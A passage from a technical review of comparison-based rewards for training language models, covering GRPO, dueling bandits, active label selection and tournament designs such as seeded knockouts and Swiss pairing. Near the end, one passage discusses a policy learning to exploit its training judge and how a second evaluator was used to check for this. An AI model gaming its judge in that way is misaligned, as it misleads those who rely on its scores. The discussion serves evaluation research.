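A win rate depends on the opponents as well as the answer, which breaks the usual justification for subtracting the group mean. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out the consequences. Write own(y) for the reward that answer y can expect and ext(y) for the total reward that the other answers can expect when y is in the group. Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO's expected update follows

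own(y) + α × ext(y), with α = −1/(N − 1).

An answer therefore benefits when the others in its group receive lower rewards. If the developer wants the highest total reward for the group, the correct weight is α = +1.

For within-group win rates, the negative weight is harmless. The total reward is a constant C, so ext(y) = C − own(y), and substituting this gives

own(y) × N/(N − 1) − C/(N − 1).

The constant does not affect the update, so GRPO's update depends on the answer's own expected win rate, multiplied by 8/7 in a group of eight. The same holds for a knockout with a random draw, where the eight answers always have seven wins in total. Setting α to +1 would give every answer the constant C and remove the training signal.

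The negative weight matters when a developer adds a bonus for answers that differ from the rest. In a group of N answers, GRPO gives a pairwise diversity bonus only (N − 2)/N of its intended weight relative to the win rate. This fraction is zero for groups of two, half for groups of four and three quarters for groups of eight.

Gao and colleagues also show that an update based on comparisons may not optimize any fixed objective. Each comparison that one answer wins is a loss for another, so improving against the current policy also changes what later answers have to beat. If the judge's preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, a policy that mostly produces rock shifts to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. A consistent judge prevents this cycle. Yu proves that when every answer has a fixed quality, only policies that produce the best answers are stable. Even then, in 3.2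 percent of 200,000 random cases, the total probability of the best answers fell for a time while a second-best answer gained.

Gao and colleagues tested rewards for diversity and for matching a distribution, not win rates. In a four-option task with a 9-billion-parameter model, all 12 runs that had a formula for the end point finished close to it. The model then answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country, with a reward for reproducing that country's mix of opinions. With two answers per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority view, and the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Team-GRPO, a version with α = +1, reduced it to 0.08. With eight answers per question, the error was 0.18 for GRPO and 0.08 for Team-GRPO.

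On open-ended prompts with two answers each, GRPO cut the average number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. But a single answer from GRPO scored higher, at 9.04 compared with 8.51 for Team-GRPO. These results confirm the identity, but the evidence for win rates is a proof and exact calculations on small sets of answers.

### Accuracy and the spread of rewards

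A reward that orders every pair of answers correctly can still train a policy slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to give, because the gradient is then tiny. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward across the policy's answers, averaged over prompts.

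In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B was trained with several reward models on the same scale, with another reward model treated as the true measure of quality. Five ordinary reward models ordered 58.7 to 66.0 percent of the policy's own pairs correctly, with reward variances of 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth kept the true order but compressed the scores, which reduced the variance to 0.11. True quality rose significantly more slowly with this perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. The less accurate models had an advantage only early in training. In longer runs, true quality levelled off sooner with them and could fall.

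Ranking accuracy was also a weak guide to training results in later tests. Shang and colleagues trained each of four policies with 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4, even after they stopped counting errors that should be harmless. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark accuracy strongly predicted how well a reward model picked the best of several answers, but training results also depended on whether the reward model and policy came from the same model family.

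*MMR1* (2025) proves that a prompt's expected improvement is at least proportional to its reward variance. The proof assumes a fixed reward function with no random verdicts, so the result does not carry over directly to comparisons. Comparing eight answers in four random pairs always gives a reward variance of 0.25, even if the answers are all equally good. A round-robin gives 0.107 with a perfect judge and about 0.036 with a judge that guesses. The four pairs use the fewest comparisons and give the largest variance, but much of that variance is noise. The policy can learn only from the part that repeats when the same answers are compared with new opponents or judged again.

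## Do dueling bandits suit reward signals?

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality, and each choice reveals a little about the option chosen. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner chooses two options at a time and finds out only which one won. The learner aims to choose good options as often as possible, even while still learning which ones are good.

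Search engines were an early application of dueling bandits. A search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods in one list and infer from a user's clicks which method the user prefers. Comparing poor methods gives users worse results. Choosing which answers in a group to compare looks like the same problem, with a judge in place of the user.

### Regret and two kinds of winner

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, assume that one option beats each of the others more than half the time. This option is called the Condorcet winner. Regret measures how far the chosen options fall short of it. If the learner compares options i and j, the regret for that round is

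½ × [P(winner beats i) − ½] + ½ × [P(winner beats j) − ½],

and the total regret is the sum over all rounds. The Borda winner is the option with the highest Borda score, the average chance of beating the others. The two winners can differ, as in this invented group of three answers.

| Chance that row beats column | A | B | C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 0.65 |
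| C | 40% | 10% | – | 0.25 |

A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C, but B is the Borda winner because it beats C so often. Comparing B with C has a regret of 0.1, comparing A with B has a regret of 0.05, and comparing A with itself has none.

Zoghi and colleagues look for the Condorcet winner because users would prefer it to any other option in a direct comparison. But round-robin win rates estimate Borda scores, so on average they would give B the highest reward here. The Condorcet and Borda winners always coincide under the Bradley-Terry model. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, there may be no Condorcet winner.

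### A confidence-bound algorithm: RUCB

Zoghi and colleagues' algorithm, Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), gives every answer the benefit of the doubt. Before round t, it computes an optimistic estimate of the chance that answer i beats answer j:

uᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ/nᵢⱼ + √(α ln t / nᵢⱼ).

Here nᵢⱼ is how many times the judge has compared i and j, wᵢⱼ is how many of those comparisons i won, and α controls how optimistic the estimate is. For a pair the judge has not compared, RUCB sets both terms of u to 1, so u is 2.

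RUCB then draws a champion at random from the answers whose u is at least ½ against every opponent. It compares the champion with the answer that has the highest u against it. The champion is also a candidate, with its u against itself fixed at ½, so RUCB compares it with itself only when every other answer's u against it has fallen to ½ or below.

The table shows some rounds for a group of eight answers, A (best) to H (worst), with a judge that is always right. It uses α = 0.51, as in Zoghi and colleagues' experiments. The champions and the choices among tied opponents are made-up random picks. Rounds 4 to 7 do not involve D.

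| Round | Champion | u of the others against the champion | Opponent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | All 2 | F | D |
| 2 | F | D 1.59, the rest 2 | C | C |
| 3 | D | F 0.75, the rest 2 | A | A |
| 8 | D | A 2.03, F 1.03, the rest 2 | A | A |

F can be the champion in round 2 despite losing to D in round 1, because its upper confidence bound u against D is still 0.59, above the 0.5 threshold. In round 8, RUCB compares D with A again, although it has not yet compared D with five of the other answers. If the judge's errors are persistent, repeating the comparison adds no information.

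RUCB is also slow to rule answers out. After t comparisons, an answer that has lost every comparison with a particular opponent drops out only if it has lost to that opponent more than 2.04 ln t times. After 28 comparisons, the number in a round-robin of eight answers, that takes seven losses. In a round-robin, H would have lost only once to each of the other seven answers, so it could still be the next champion.

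The theoretical guarantee concerns much longer runs. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) reports that for K options and T rounds, regret must grow at least in proportion to K log T, and that RUCB achieves this rate when there is a Condorcet winner. Zoghi and colleagues also give explicit constants, which show when the guarantee begins to matter. Suppose A beats each of the other seven answers 70 percent of the time. With α = 1 and a 10 percent tolerance for failure, their bound on the total regret is

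384 + 490 ln t.

Each comparison in this group has a regret of at most 0.2, so total regret after t comparisons is at most 0.2t. The regret bound is lower than this only after about 27,000 comparisons, or roughly 960 round-robins. With α = 0.51, the bound is no lower than 0.2t for the first 10²²⁶ comparisons, so it rules out no behaviour over that span.

RUCB does much better in practice than these bounds suggest. In tests with 16 to 64 search-ranking methods, it accumulated a fifth to a tenth as much regret as the strongest earlier algorithm and needed about a fifth as many comparisons to reach higher accuracy. But those tests ran for up to 4.5 million comparisons.

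### A sampling algorithm: Double Thompson Sampling

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, choose pairs by random draws instead of optimistic estimates. For each pair i and j, their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the chance that i beats j. The distribution starts uniform between 0 and 1, then becomes Beta(i's wins + 1, j's wins + 1), which narrows as results accumulate.

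To choose the first answer, the algorithm draws one value for each pair and picks the answer that beats the most others according to those values. It then draws new values for every other answer against the first one, and picks the answer with the highest value as the opponent. The first answer's value against itself is fixed at ½. Confidence bounds like RUCB's exclude unlikely winners from the first choice. In the second choice, they exclude answers that have already clearly beaten the first answer.

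Suppose that in round 1, for a group of eight answers, the draws put D ahead of six others, the most of any answer. The algorithm then draws a new value for each of the other seven. F's is the highest, at 0.93, so the judge compares D with F. (If all seven values are below ½, which has a 1 in 128 chance, the algorithm compares D with itself and wastes the call.) If D beats F, the distribution for that pair becomes Beta(2, 1), so the first set of draws in round 2 puts D ahead of F with probability 75 percent. Seven straight wins over F would raise this to 99.6 percent.

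The algorithm still works without a Condorcet winner. It looks for a Copeland winner, an answer that beats the most others, which always exists. Wu and Liu prove that regret, which they measure by how many opponents the chosen answers beat, grows at most in proportion to K² log T. When there is a Condorcet winner, the rate improves to K log T + K² log log T. Their bound also includes an unspecified constant. Even ignoring that constant, if there are eight answers and the better one in each pair wins 70 percent of comparisons, the bound is no use before about 17,000 comparisons.

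In tests with five search-ranking methods, Double Thompson Sampling had lower regret than earlier algorithms when there was a Condorcet winner. Wu and Liu also found that it tolerates delayed results. This is useful in training because judge calls can run in parallel if the algorithm can choose several pairs before any verdicts arrive.

### Why low regret is the wrong goal within a group

A judge call costs about the same whether the two answers are good or bad, and comparing two bad answers harms no user. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures only the quality of the final policy during training and uses regret for deployment, when users see both answers in each comparison.

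Low-regret algorithms also compare weak answers less and less often, but a policy update depends on which of those answers to discourage and by how much. For eight answers in a consistent order, the GRPO advantages are ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. The best answer accounts for only 22 percent of their total absolute value, and the four worst account for half. If the algorithm identified only the winner, and the reward were 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest, the second-best answer would get the same penalty as the worst. Once the algorithm has identified the winner with high confidence, it keeps comparing that answer with itself, which incurs no regret and provides no information.

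A larger problem is that each answer appears in only one group, so a bandit algorithm that treats answers as separate options has to start over with every group. In the training run of 7,680 groups described earlier, a round-robin for each group would take 215,040 comparisons in total. That would be enough for the guarantees above to matter if all the comparisons were among the same eight answers.

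### Learning across prompts

Contextual dueling bandits avoid starting over with each prompt by assuming that one reward function r covers all prompts. In each round the learner receives a prompt x, called the context, and chooses two answers a and b to compare. The rewards r(x, a) and r(x, b) are the answers' log-strengths in the Bradley-Terry model. The learner estimates r from all the verdicts so far, so a verdict on one prompt can improve the estimates for other prompts.

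A verdict gives the most information about the gap r(x, a) − r(x, b) when the two answers are evenly matched. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a wins, so an even match gives about 25 times as much as one that a wins 99 percent of the time. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deal with lopsided comparisons by first choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward. They then choose an opponent that also has a high estimated reward, but whose gap to the first answer is uncertain.

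*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) shows how a learned reward model can supply rewards for a whole group of answers. Its basic online method samples 16 answers to each prompt but compares only one randomly chosen pair. The result updates the reward model, which then scores all 16 answers to provide the training signal for the policy.

A more advanced version also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and uses this to choose which answers to compare. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy, it needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a method that used 200,000. The new method also kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed, whereas the weaker one collected all of its comparisons on answers from the initial policy, so the choice of pairs does not explain the whole saving. The comparisons came from a reward model that simulated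 human choices, and the same model judged the final policies.

### AERO: sending only the uncertain prompts to the judge

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use a learned reward model to decide which prompts need a judge at all. The policy samples 20 answers to each of 128 prompts per step. An ensemble of 20 small reward models, which share one text encoder, then scores the answers, and each model votes for its favourite. The disagreement on a prompt is the entropy of the votes:

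−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of votes for answer j. It is 0 if all 20 models agree, 0.33 if they split 18 to 2, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers.

AERO divides each batch of prompts into high- and low-disagreement groups, using the threshold that best separates the two. For each high-disagreement prompt, it draws one of the ensemble's 20 models at random and takes the answer that model scores highest. It pairs this answer with the one whose reward gap to it varies most across the ensemble. The judge then picks the better of the two.

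On low-disagreement prompts, AERO chooses the pair the ensemble is most confident about and uses the ensemble's prediction as the label. In both groups, it drops pairs for which the reward models predict a near-even preference. AERO trains the policy on both the judge's and the ensemble's labels through direct preference optimisation (DPO), but it trains the ensemble only on the judge's labels. The judge labels every prompt in the first eight steps because the ensemble is still untrained.

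The table compares AERO with online DPO, which labels two random answers from the current policy for every prompt, and with SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble to choose pairs. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the number of judge labels in brackets.

| Policy | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
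| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 51 to 57 percent fewer labels than online DPO and produced better policies on AlpacaEval. Compared with SEA, it used 30 to 40 percent fewer labels and produced policies of about the same quality on the two Llama models and slightly better quality on Qwen. But on Arena-Hard, the 8B policy scored 17.2 percent after AERO training, 17.7 percent after online DPO and 17.0 percent before any training, with overlapping margins of error. The AlpacaEval gains may therefore not carry over to harder prompts.

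Online DPO differs from AERO in several ways, so a better test of the routing is to compare AERO with a version that sends random prompts to the judge but is otherwise identical. In three pairs of runs with Llama-3.2-1B, AERO's average win rate against the initial policy was higher than the random version's at every label budget they shared. Disagreement is therefore a useful signal for routing, at least when the judge labels a little under half the prompts.

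The number of prompts the judge labels seems to matter less. Singhal and colleagues also tried sending the judge a fixed share of prompts, always those with the most disagreement.

| Share of prompts judged | Judge labels | Win rate against the initial policy |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| AERO's own threshold, about 46% | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6% |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

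Judging 15 percent of the prompts worked about as well as judging 65 percent. Each fixed share had only one run, so the small differences in win rate may be chance, but AERO's automatic threshold clearly led to more labels than necessary. Singhal and colleagues did not test random routing at 15 percent. If 10,400 random labels would have worked as well, most of the saving would come from using fewer labels, not from choosing them carefully.

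The judge agreed with only 76.4 percent of the 6,381 ensemble labels checked, even though these were the pairs the ensemble was most confident about. The policy still improved, which fits the earlier evidence that training can tolerate many wrong verdicts. The judge was a reward model that always gave the same verdict on a given pair, so these experiments do not show how well AERO works when verdicts flip at random.

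AERO also needs more computation. Across three runs with Llama-3.2-1B, it used about 160 GPU-hours and 81,800 labels, compared with 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 labels for online DPO. Each extra GPU-hour saved about 1,200 labels, so AERO is cheaper overall if a label costs more than about three seconds of GPU time. A human label easily costs that much and a comparison of long transcripts may, but a small judge's comparison of short chat answers may not. Much of the extra computation went into sampling 20 answers per prompt instead of two, but GRPO already samples a group of answers per prompt. At equal computation, online DPO was ahead early in training, but AERO overtook it after about 12 GPU-hours per run.

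### ActiveDPO and the random baseline

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the reward implicit in DPO, which depends on how probable an answer is under the policy relative to a reference model. For each candidate pair, ActiveDPO computes a gradient, which measures how changes to the policy's parameters would affect the difference between the two answers' rewards. It selects the pairs with the largest gradients in directions that earlier selected pairs have not covered. To make this practical, it compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers, but it still needs a forward and a backward pass through the policy for every candidate.

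Each round, the policy generated three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 candidate pairs. ActiveDPO selected 50 of them for labelling. It generally achieved higher average rewards than random selection with the same number of labels, in tests on summarisation and long answers to questions with three policies of 2 to 7 billion parameters. An older method that selects pairs by their estimated reward gap did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform more alike with larger models and noisy data. They used the same reward model to label the pairs and to score the final policies.

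Random selection was hard to beat in other experiments. Li and colleagues trained reward models on 6,400 labels from a large preference dataset. With a standard fitting method, choosing the most uncertain pairs gave 69.8 percent accuracy, and choosing random pairs gave 69.5 percent. With their own faster method, the figures were 70.4 and 69.0 percent. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO with small modern models, even with several judges. It attributes this to the models' strong pretraining and to the variety already present in the current policy's answers. It tested only one strategy, which chose prompts by entropy and then pairs by reward margin, so selecting by ensemble disagreement might still help.

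A better selection rule might still help. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many existing rules come from general experimental design and suit preference data poorly, and they report higher label efficiency with rules designed for it. A test of such a rule should give the random baseline the same candidate answers, reward model and synthetic labels, and run it at several label budgets. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether the rule helped or the policy would have needed fewer comparisons anyway.

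## Which tournament designs have kept policy quality in training?

A tournament, like a bandit algorithm, uses earlier verdicts to choose the next pair, but it follows a simple schedule instead of estimating how uncertain each pair is. A tournament of eight answers can therefore finish after about a dozen comparisons. Some tournament rewards have trained policies about as well as all-pairs comparison did, and a few have done better. The evidence is thin because none of the training studies below reports repeated runs with different random seeds, and only two of their comparisons between designs use equal numbers of judge calls.

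### The same eight answers in five designs

This example uses eight answers, labelled from A (best) to H (worst), and a judge that is always right. If a design draws its first round at random, the pairs are A–B, C–F, D–H and E–G.

In an anchor design with D as the reference, A, B and C beat D, while E, F, G and H lose to it. These seven comparisons can all run at once, but they give no order among the three winners or among the four losers.

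The reference can also be a random member of the group. Writing-Zero, a 2025 method by Jia and colleagues for training on open-ended writing, gives each answer a positive or negative advantage depending on whether it beats the reference. If the reference is A, the other seven answers all lose, and if it is H, they all win. The advantages follow the answers' win rates only on average over many draws. Song and colleagues note that this shortcut may reduce performance by an unknown amount.

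In a knockout, winners advance and losers drop out. A, C, D and E win their first matches. A then beats C, D beats E, and A beats D in the final. A has three wins, D has two, C and E have one each, and B, F, G and H have none. D finishes second although it is only the fourth-best answer. B, the second-best, ties with the worst answers because it met A in the first round.

A seeded knockout starts from a rough ranking so that strong answers meet late. In the version Zhang and colleagues designed for ArenaRL, this ranking comes from seven anchor comparisons, in each of which the judge gives both answers a numerical score. Suppose D is again the anchor and the scores seed the answers in the order B, A, C, D, F, E, G, H, which is correct except for two swaps of neighbours. The first round pairs the top seed with the bottom seed and continues inwards, giving B–H, A–G, C–E and D–F. B then beats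 C, A beats D, and A beats B in the final. The resulting ranking is A, then B, then C and D tied, then E, F, G and H tied.

Two of these 14 comparisons are rematches, because D meets F and A in both the seeding phase and the knockout. The anchor always plays at least one knockout match, which repeats a seeding comparison, so a seeded knockout of eight covers at most 13 different pairs. Rematches add no information if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

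In double elimination, an answer drops out after its second loss. The winners' bracket runs as in the plain knockout, and answers that lose there move to a second bracket. In the first round of the second bracket, B beats F and G beats H. C and E join after losing in the second round of the winners' bracket, and B beats E while C beats G. B then beats C, and next beats D, which has just lost to A. In the last match, A beats B. The 14 comparisons produce the order A, B, D, C, with E and G tied behind them and F and H tied last. If B had won the last match, both finalists would have had one loss, and some formats would add a fifteenth comparison.

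No answer is eliminated in a Swiss tournament. Each round pairs answers with the same record, so the second round is A–C, D–E, B–F and G–H. In the third, A beats D, C beats E, B beats G and F beats H. A then has three wins, B, C and D have two, E, F and G have one, and H has none. A common tie-break, the Buchholz score, adds up the wins of an answer's opponents. B and C score 5 and D scores 4, while E, F and G score 5, 4 and 3, which puts them in the right order. After 12 comparisons, only B and C are still tied.

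The table shows how many of the 28 pairs each design orders correctly, leaves tied or reverses. "Stages" is the number of rounds that must run one after another.

| Design | Comparisons | Stages | Final order, ties in brackets | Right / tied / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor (D) | 7 | 1 | (A B C) D (E F G H) | 19 / 9 / 0 |
| Knockout | 7 | 3 | A D (C E) (B F G H) | 17 / 7 / 4 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 4 | A B (C D) (E F G H) | 21 / 7 / 0 |
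| Double elimination | 14 | 6 | A B D C (E G) (F H) | 24 / 2 / 2 |
| Swiss with tie-break | 12 | 3 | A (B C) D E F G H | 27 / 1 / 0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 1 | A B C D E F G H | 28 / 0 / 0 |

The Swiss result was partly due to a lucky draw. If the first round had paired A with B, C with D, E with F, and G with H, E would have finished with two wins and D with one.

The designs also differ in how much one wrong verdict can affect an answer's reward. Zhang and colleagues turn the final places into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for first to 0 for last, which gives first place an advantage of +1.53 and fifth place −0.22. If the judge wrongly prefers G to A in the first round of the seeded knockout, A can finish no higher than fifth, and the update makes the best answer in the group less likely. In a round-robin, the same mistake leaves A with six wins out of seven and an advantage of +1.25. If the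 mistake comes in A's first Swiss match, A can't finish first, but it wins its other two matches and finishes between second and fourth, still with a positive advantage. In double elimination, A can still finish first. The seeded knockout makes such a mistake less likely, because its first-round opponents are usually far apart in quality.

### ArenaRL: five designs in one training setup

Zhang and colleagues published the most direct comparison in January 2026. They trained a travel-planning agent with every design in the table except the plain knockout. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, first fine-tuned on 2,600 example transcripts. Each training step used eight prompts with eight answers each. The judge, Qwen3-Max, compared two answers at a time and scored each using a rubric for the reasoning, the tool calls and the final plan. It judged each pair in both orders, and the software added up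 the scores. A design with 14 comparisons therefore needed 28 judge calls.

Besides picking winners, those scores rank A, B and C in the anchor design by how well each scored beside the anchor, and they break ties between answers eliminated in the same round in the elimination designs. The tournaments in this study therefore have fewer ties than the table above shows, but their rankings depend partly on scores given in different comparisons.

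The anchor was one of the eight answers. It was generated by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, while the other seven were sampled at a temperature of 0.8. The anchor also received a reward and was included in the update. Yu's proof that random comparisons give the right update on average assumes that all answers are independent samples from the policy, so it does not cover the anchor.

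The test set had 250 queries, 50 for each of five kinds of task. Two judges, Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet, compared each policy's output with a reference output from a strong commercial model. The table gives the percentage of untied comparisons that the policy won. In the Search task, the agent has to find suitable places near a location. The last column averages the other four tasks.

| Reward design | Comparisons per group | Mean win rate | Search | Mean of the other four |
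|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

The seeded knockout came within 0.4 points of all-pairs comparison. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to the number of answers, N, rather than N², but for eight answers it only halves the number. They also list the Swiss design as needing N log N comparisons, which would be 24 for eight answers. Its three rounds of four matches take only 12, two fewer than the seeded knockout, and its first round was unseeded.

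Almost all of the difference between the designs comes from Search. On the other four tasks, the five designs are within 1.4 points of each other, and the seeded knockout is the lowest. The seeded knockout and all-pairs comparison may suit Search, or those two training runs may have turned out better on it by chance. The choice of test queries also adds uncertainty. A win rate has a standard error of roughly 7 points with 50 queries and about 3 with 250, so a gap of 4 or 5 points between two mean win rates is weak evidence that one design is better.

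The seeded knockout beat double elimination by 2.3 points in one of the two equal-budget comparisons in the literature covered here. Zhang and colleagues credit the seeding, which keeps good answers from eliminating each other early, but the two designs also differ in format. A cleaner test would compare the seeded knockout with two unseeded knockouts whose wins are added together, which would also take 14 comparisons. The study did not include any unseeded knockouts.

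The best argument for tournaments in these results is that they allow larger groups without many more judge comparisons. With a seeded knockout, the mean win rate rose from 20.8 percent for groups of two to 32.5 for groups of eight and 41.8 for groups of sixteen. A seeded knockout of sixteen answers takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a round-robin of eight, which reached only 32.9 percent, though the policy has to generate twice as many answers per prompt. The improvement came from planning tasks such as one-day trips, where the win rate rose from 34.9 to 58.0 percent, while Search fell slightly to 66.1. Zhang and colleagues did not run all-pairs comparison on groups of sixteen, where the seeded knockout would save three quarters of the comparisons, so it is unknown how much quality the knockout gives up at that size.

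The same design beat pointwise rewards by a wide margin. On travel planning, two pointwise methods reached 16.4 and 17.2 percent, hardly better than before training. On tasks that required agents to search the web and write reports, the tournament-trained agent produced a valid answer 99 percent of the time, compared with 17 and 21 percent for the pointwise-trained agents, which often ran out of context. On three writing benchmarks, the tournament-trained model's average score was 80.3, compared with 73.6 and 73.0. But the pointwise judge saw only the final answers, whereas the tournament judge also saw the reasoning and tool calls. On the two agent tasks, the judges in the final test also looked at the reasoning. The gap therefore includes any benefit from showing the judge more of each transcript.

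Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two test judges, so half of each win rate comes from the judge that the policy was trained to score well with. The test judges agreed with people in 73.9 percent of cases, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. This agreement does not show whether the five designs would rank in the same order with a different judge.

### Tournament-GRPO: repeated knockouts

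In May 2026, Yang and colleagues tested a method that runs several knockouts on the same eight answers, each with a new random draw, instead of using the budget to seed one knockout. An answer gets a point for every match it wins, and the software adds up the points across knockouts and rescales them so that the best answer in the group gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0. Every answer also gets a point if it follows the required format. A new draw mostly creates new pairs, so repeated knockouts are useful even if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair. In the earlier example, B would leave the bottom group as soon as a draw paired it with an answer other than A in the first round.

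They also tried tournaments in groups of four, where the judge reads four answers in one call and picks two to advance. With eight answers, the judge needs two calls to reduce the field to four and a third to pick the final two. With the draw used above, the first call would cover A, B, C and F, and the second D, E, G and H. A, B, D and E would advance, and A and B would win the third call. A and B would have two points, D and E one, and the other four none. Each call is longer than a pairwise one, but the judge reads 12 answer texts in total, compared with 14 for a binary knockout and 56 for a round-robin.

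The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained to search the web and write long reports. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge during training and also the main evaluator on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks. The table gives the overall scores after one and two passes through the training prompts.

| Reward design | Judge calls per group | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
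| All pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| 1 binary knockout | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 binary knockouts | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 binary knockouts | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 binary knockouts | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| 8 binary knockouts | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| 1 tournament in groups of four | 3 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 tournaments in groups of four | 6 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 tournaments in groups of four | 9 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
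| 4 tournaments in groups of four | 12 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 tournaments in groups of four | 24 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

Yang and colleagues highlight the run with three binary knockouts, which used a quarter fewer calls than all-pairs comparison and beat it by 6.0 points after one epoch. After two epochs, the same run trailed all-pairs comparison by 2.8 points. A single tournament in groups of four used only three calls and beat all-pairs comparison by 2.5 points after one epoch and 2.6 after two.

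Four binary knockouts use 28 calls, the same number as the round-robin, so this is the other equal-budget test. The two designs scored almost the same after one epoch, at 46.33 and 46.25, but the knockouts were 4.5 points ahead after two. It would be surprising if the ranking alone produced a lead this large, because a round-robin covers every pair, while repeated random knockouts cover some pairs several times and miss others. One possible explanation is that knockouts give extra weight to the top of the ranking, as the earlier formula for expected wins shows, and that this suited the task. The lead could also be due to chance.

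The differences in policy scores between numbers of repeated tournaments seem to be due to chance. Apart from the rescaling, an extra tournament does not change an answer's expected points per tournament. It only makes the total less noisy, so policy scores should rise with the number of repeats and gradually level off. Instead, after two epochs, the scores for one, two, three, four and eight binary knockouts went up, down, up and down again. With groups of four, eight tournaments produced the worst policy of the ten after one epoch and the best after two.

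Yang and colleagues suggest that binary knockouts help early in training, when answers differ widely, and groups of four help later, when most answers are decent. The effect of repeating the tournament varied across their experiments. In the main setup, running three tournaments in groups of four gave the worst score after two epochs, 46.04. With a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, three tournaments gave the best score of the four settings tested, 48.94. With another judge, three tournaments ranked third of four.

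The ten tournament runs average 47.1 points after one epoch and 51.8 after two, only 0.9 and 1.2 points above the all-pairs run. Their scores have standard deviations of 3.9 and 3.1 points. If most of this variation is chance, a single run's score can vary by roughly that much. In that case, tournaments with a few calls did about as well as a round-robin, and the large leads of particular settings are mostly luck. Repeating a few runs with new seeds would show whether this is true, but each run took between 1,696 and 3,648 GPU-hours.

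If the same model is used for training and evaluation, a policy that has learned to exploit the judge will also do well in the evaluation. To check for this, Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, evaluate the policies from the end of the first epoch. All scores fell, but the all-pairs policy still scored higher than the best pointwise policy, 35.5 to 33.5. The four tournament policies scored between 38.6 and 43.1. One of them, trained with three tournaments, had scored below all-pairs with the original evaluator but now scored above it. Three repeated evaluations of each policy differed by about 0.1 points, which measures the evaluator's consistency but not how much the result would change with a new training run.

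The new evaluator belongs to the same model family as the training judge, so the two may share some preferences. HealthBench-Professional, a test on medical questions, changed the task as well. The original model scored 47.3 and the all-pairs policy 51.7. The policies trained with one, two, three and four binary knockouts scored 51.3, 52.5, 51.6 and 51.1, respectively. The three-knockout policy, which had led by 6 points on research reports, was slightly behind the all-pairs policy on this test. The four-knockout policy, which used as many judge calls in training as the all-pairs policy, was also slightly behind it. These results favour neither design, but they suggest that the seven comparisons in one knockout can train a policy about as well as the 28 in all-pairs.

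### Swiss scheduling for software agents

Agents that fix software can be rewarded according to whether their fix passes a test suite. But when all eight attempts at a task fail, their rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from them. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) used comparisons to rank the failed attempts, with the current policy as the judge. The judge reads shortened transcripts of two failed attempts together with the correct fix, which the policy is not given while working on the task. It then judges which attempt made more progress and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong.

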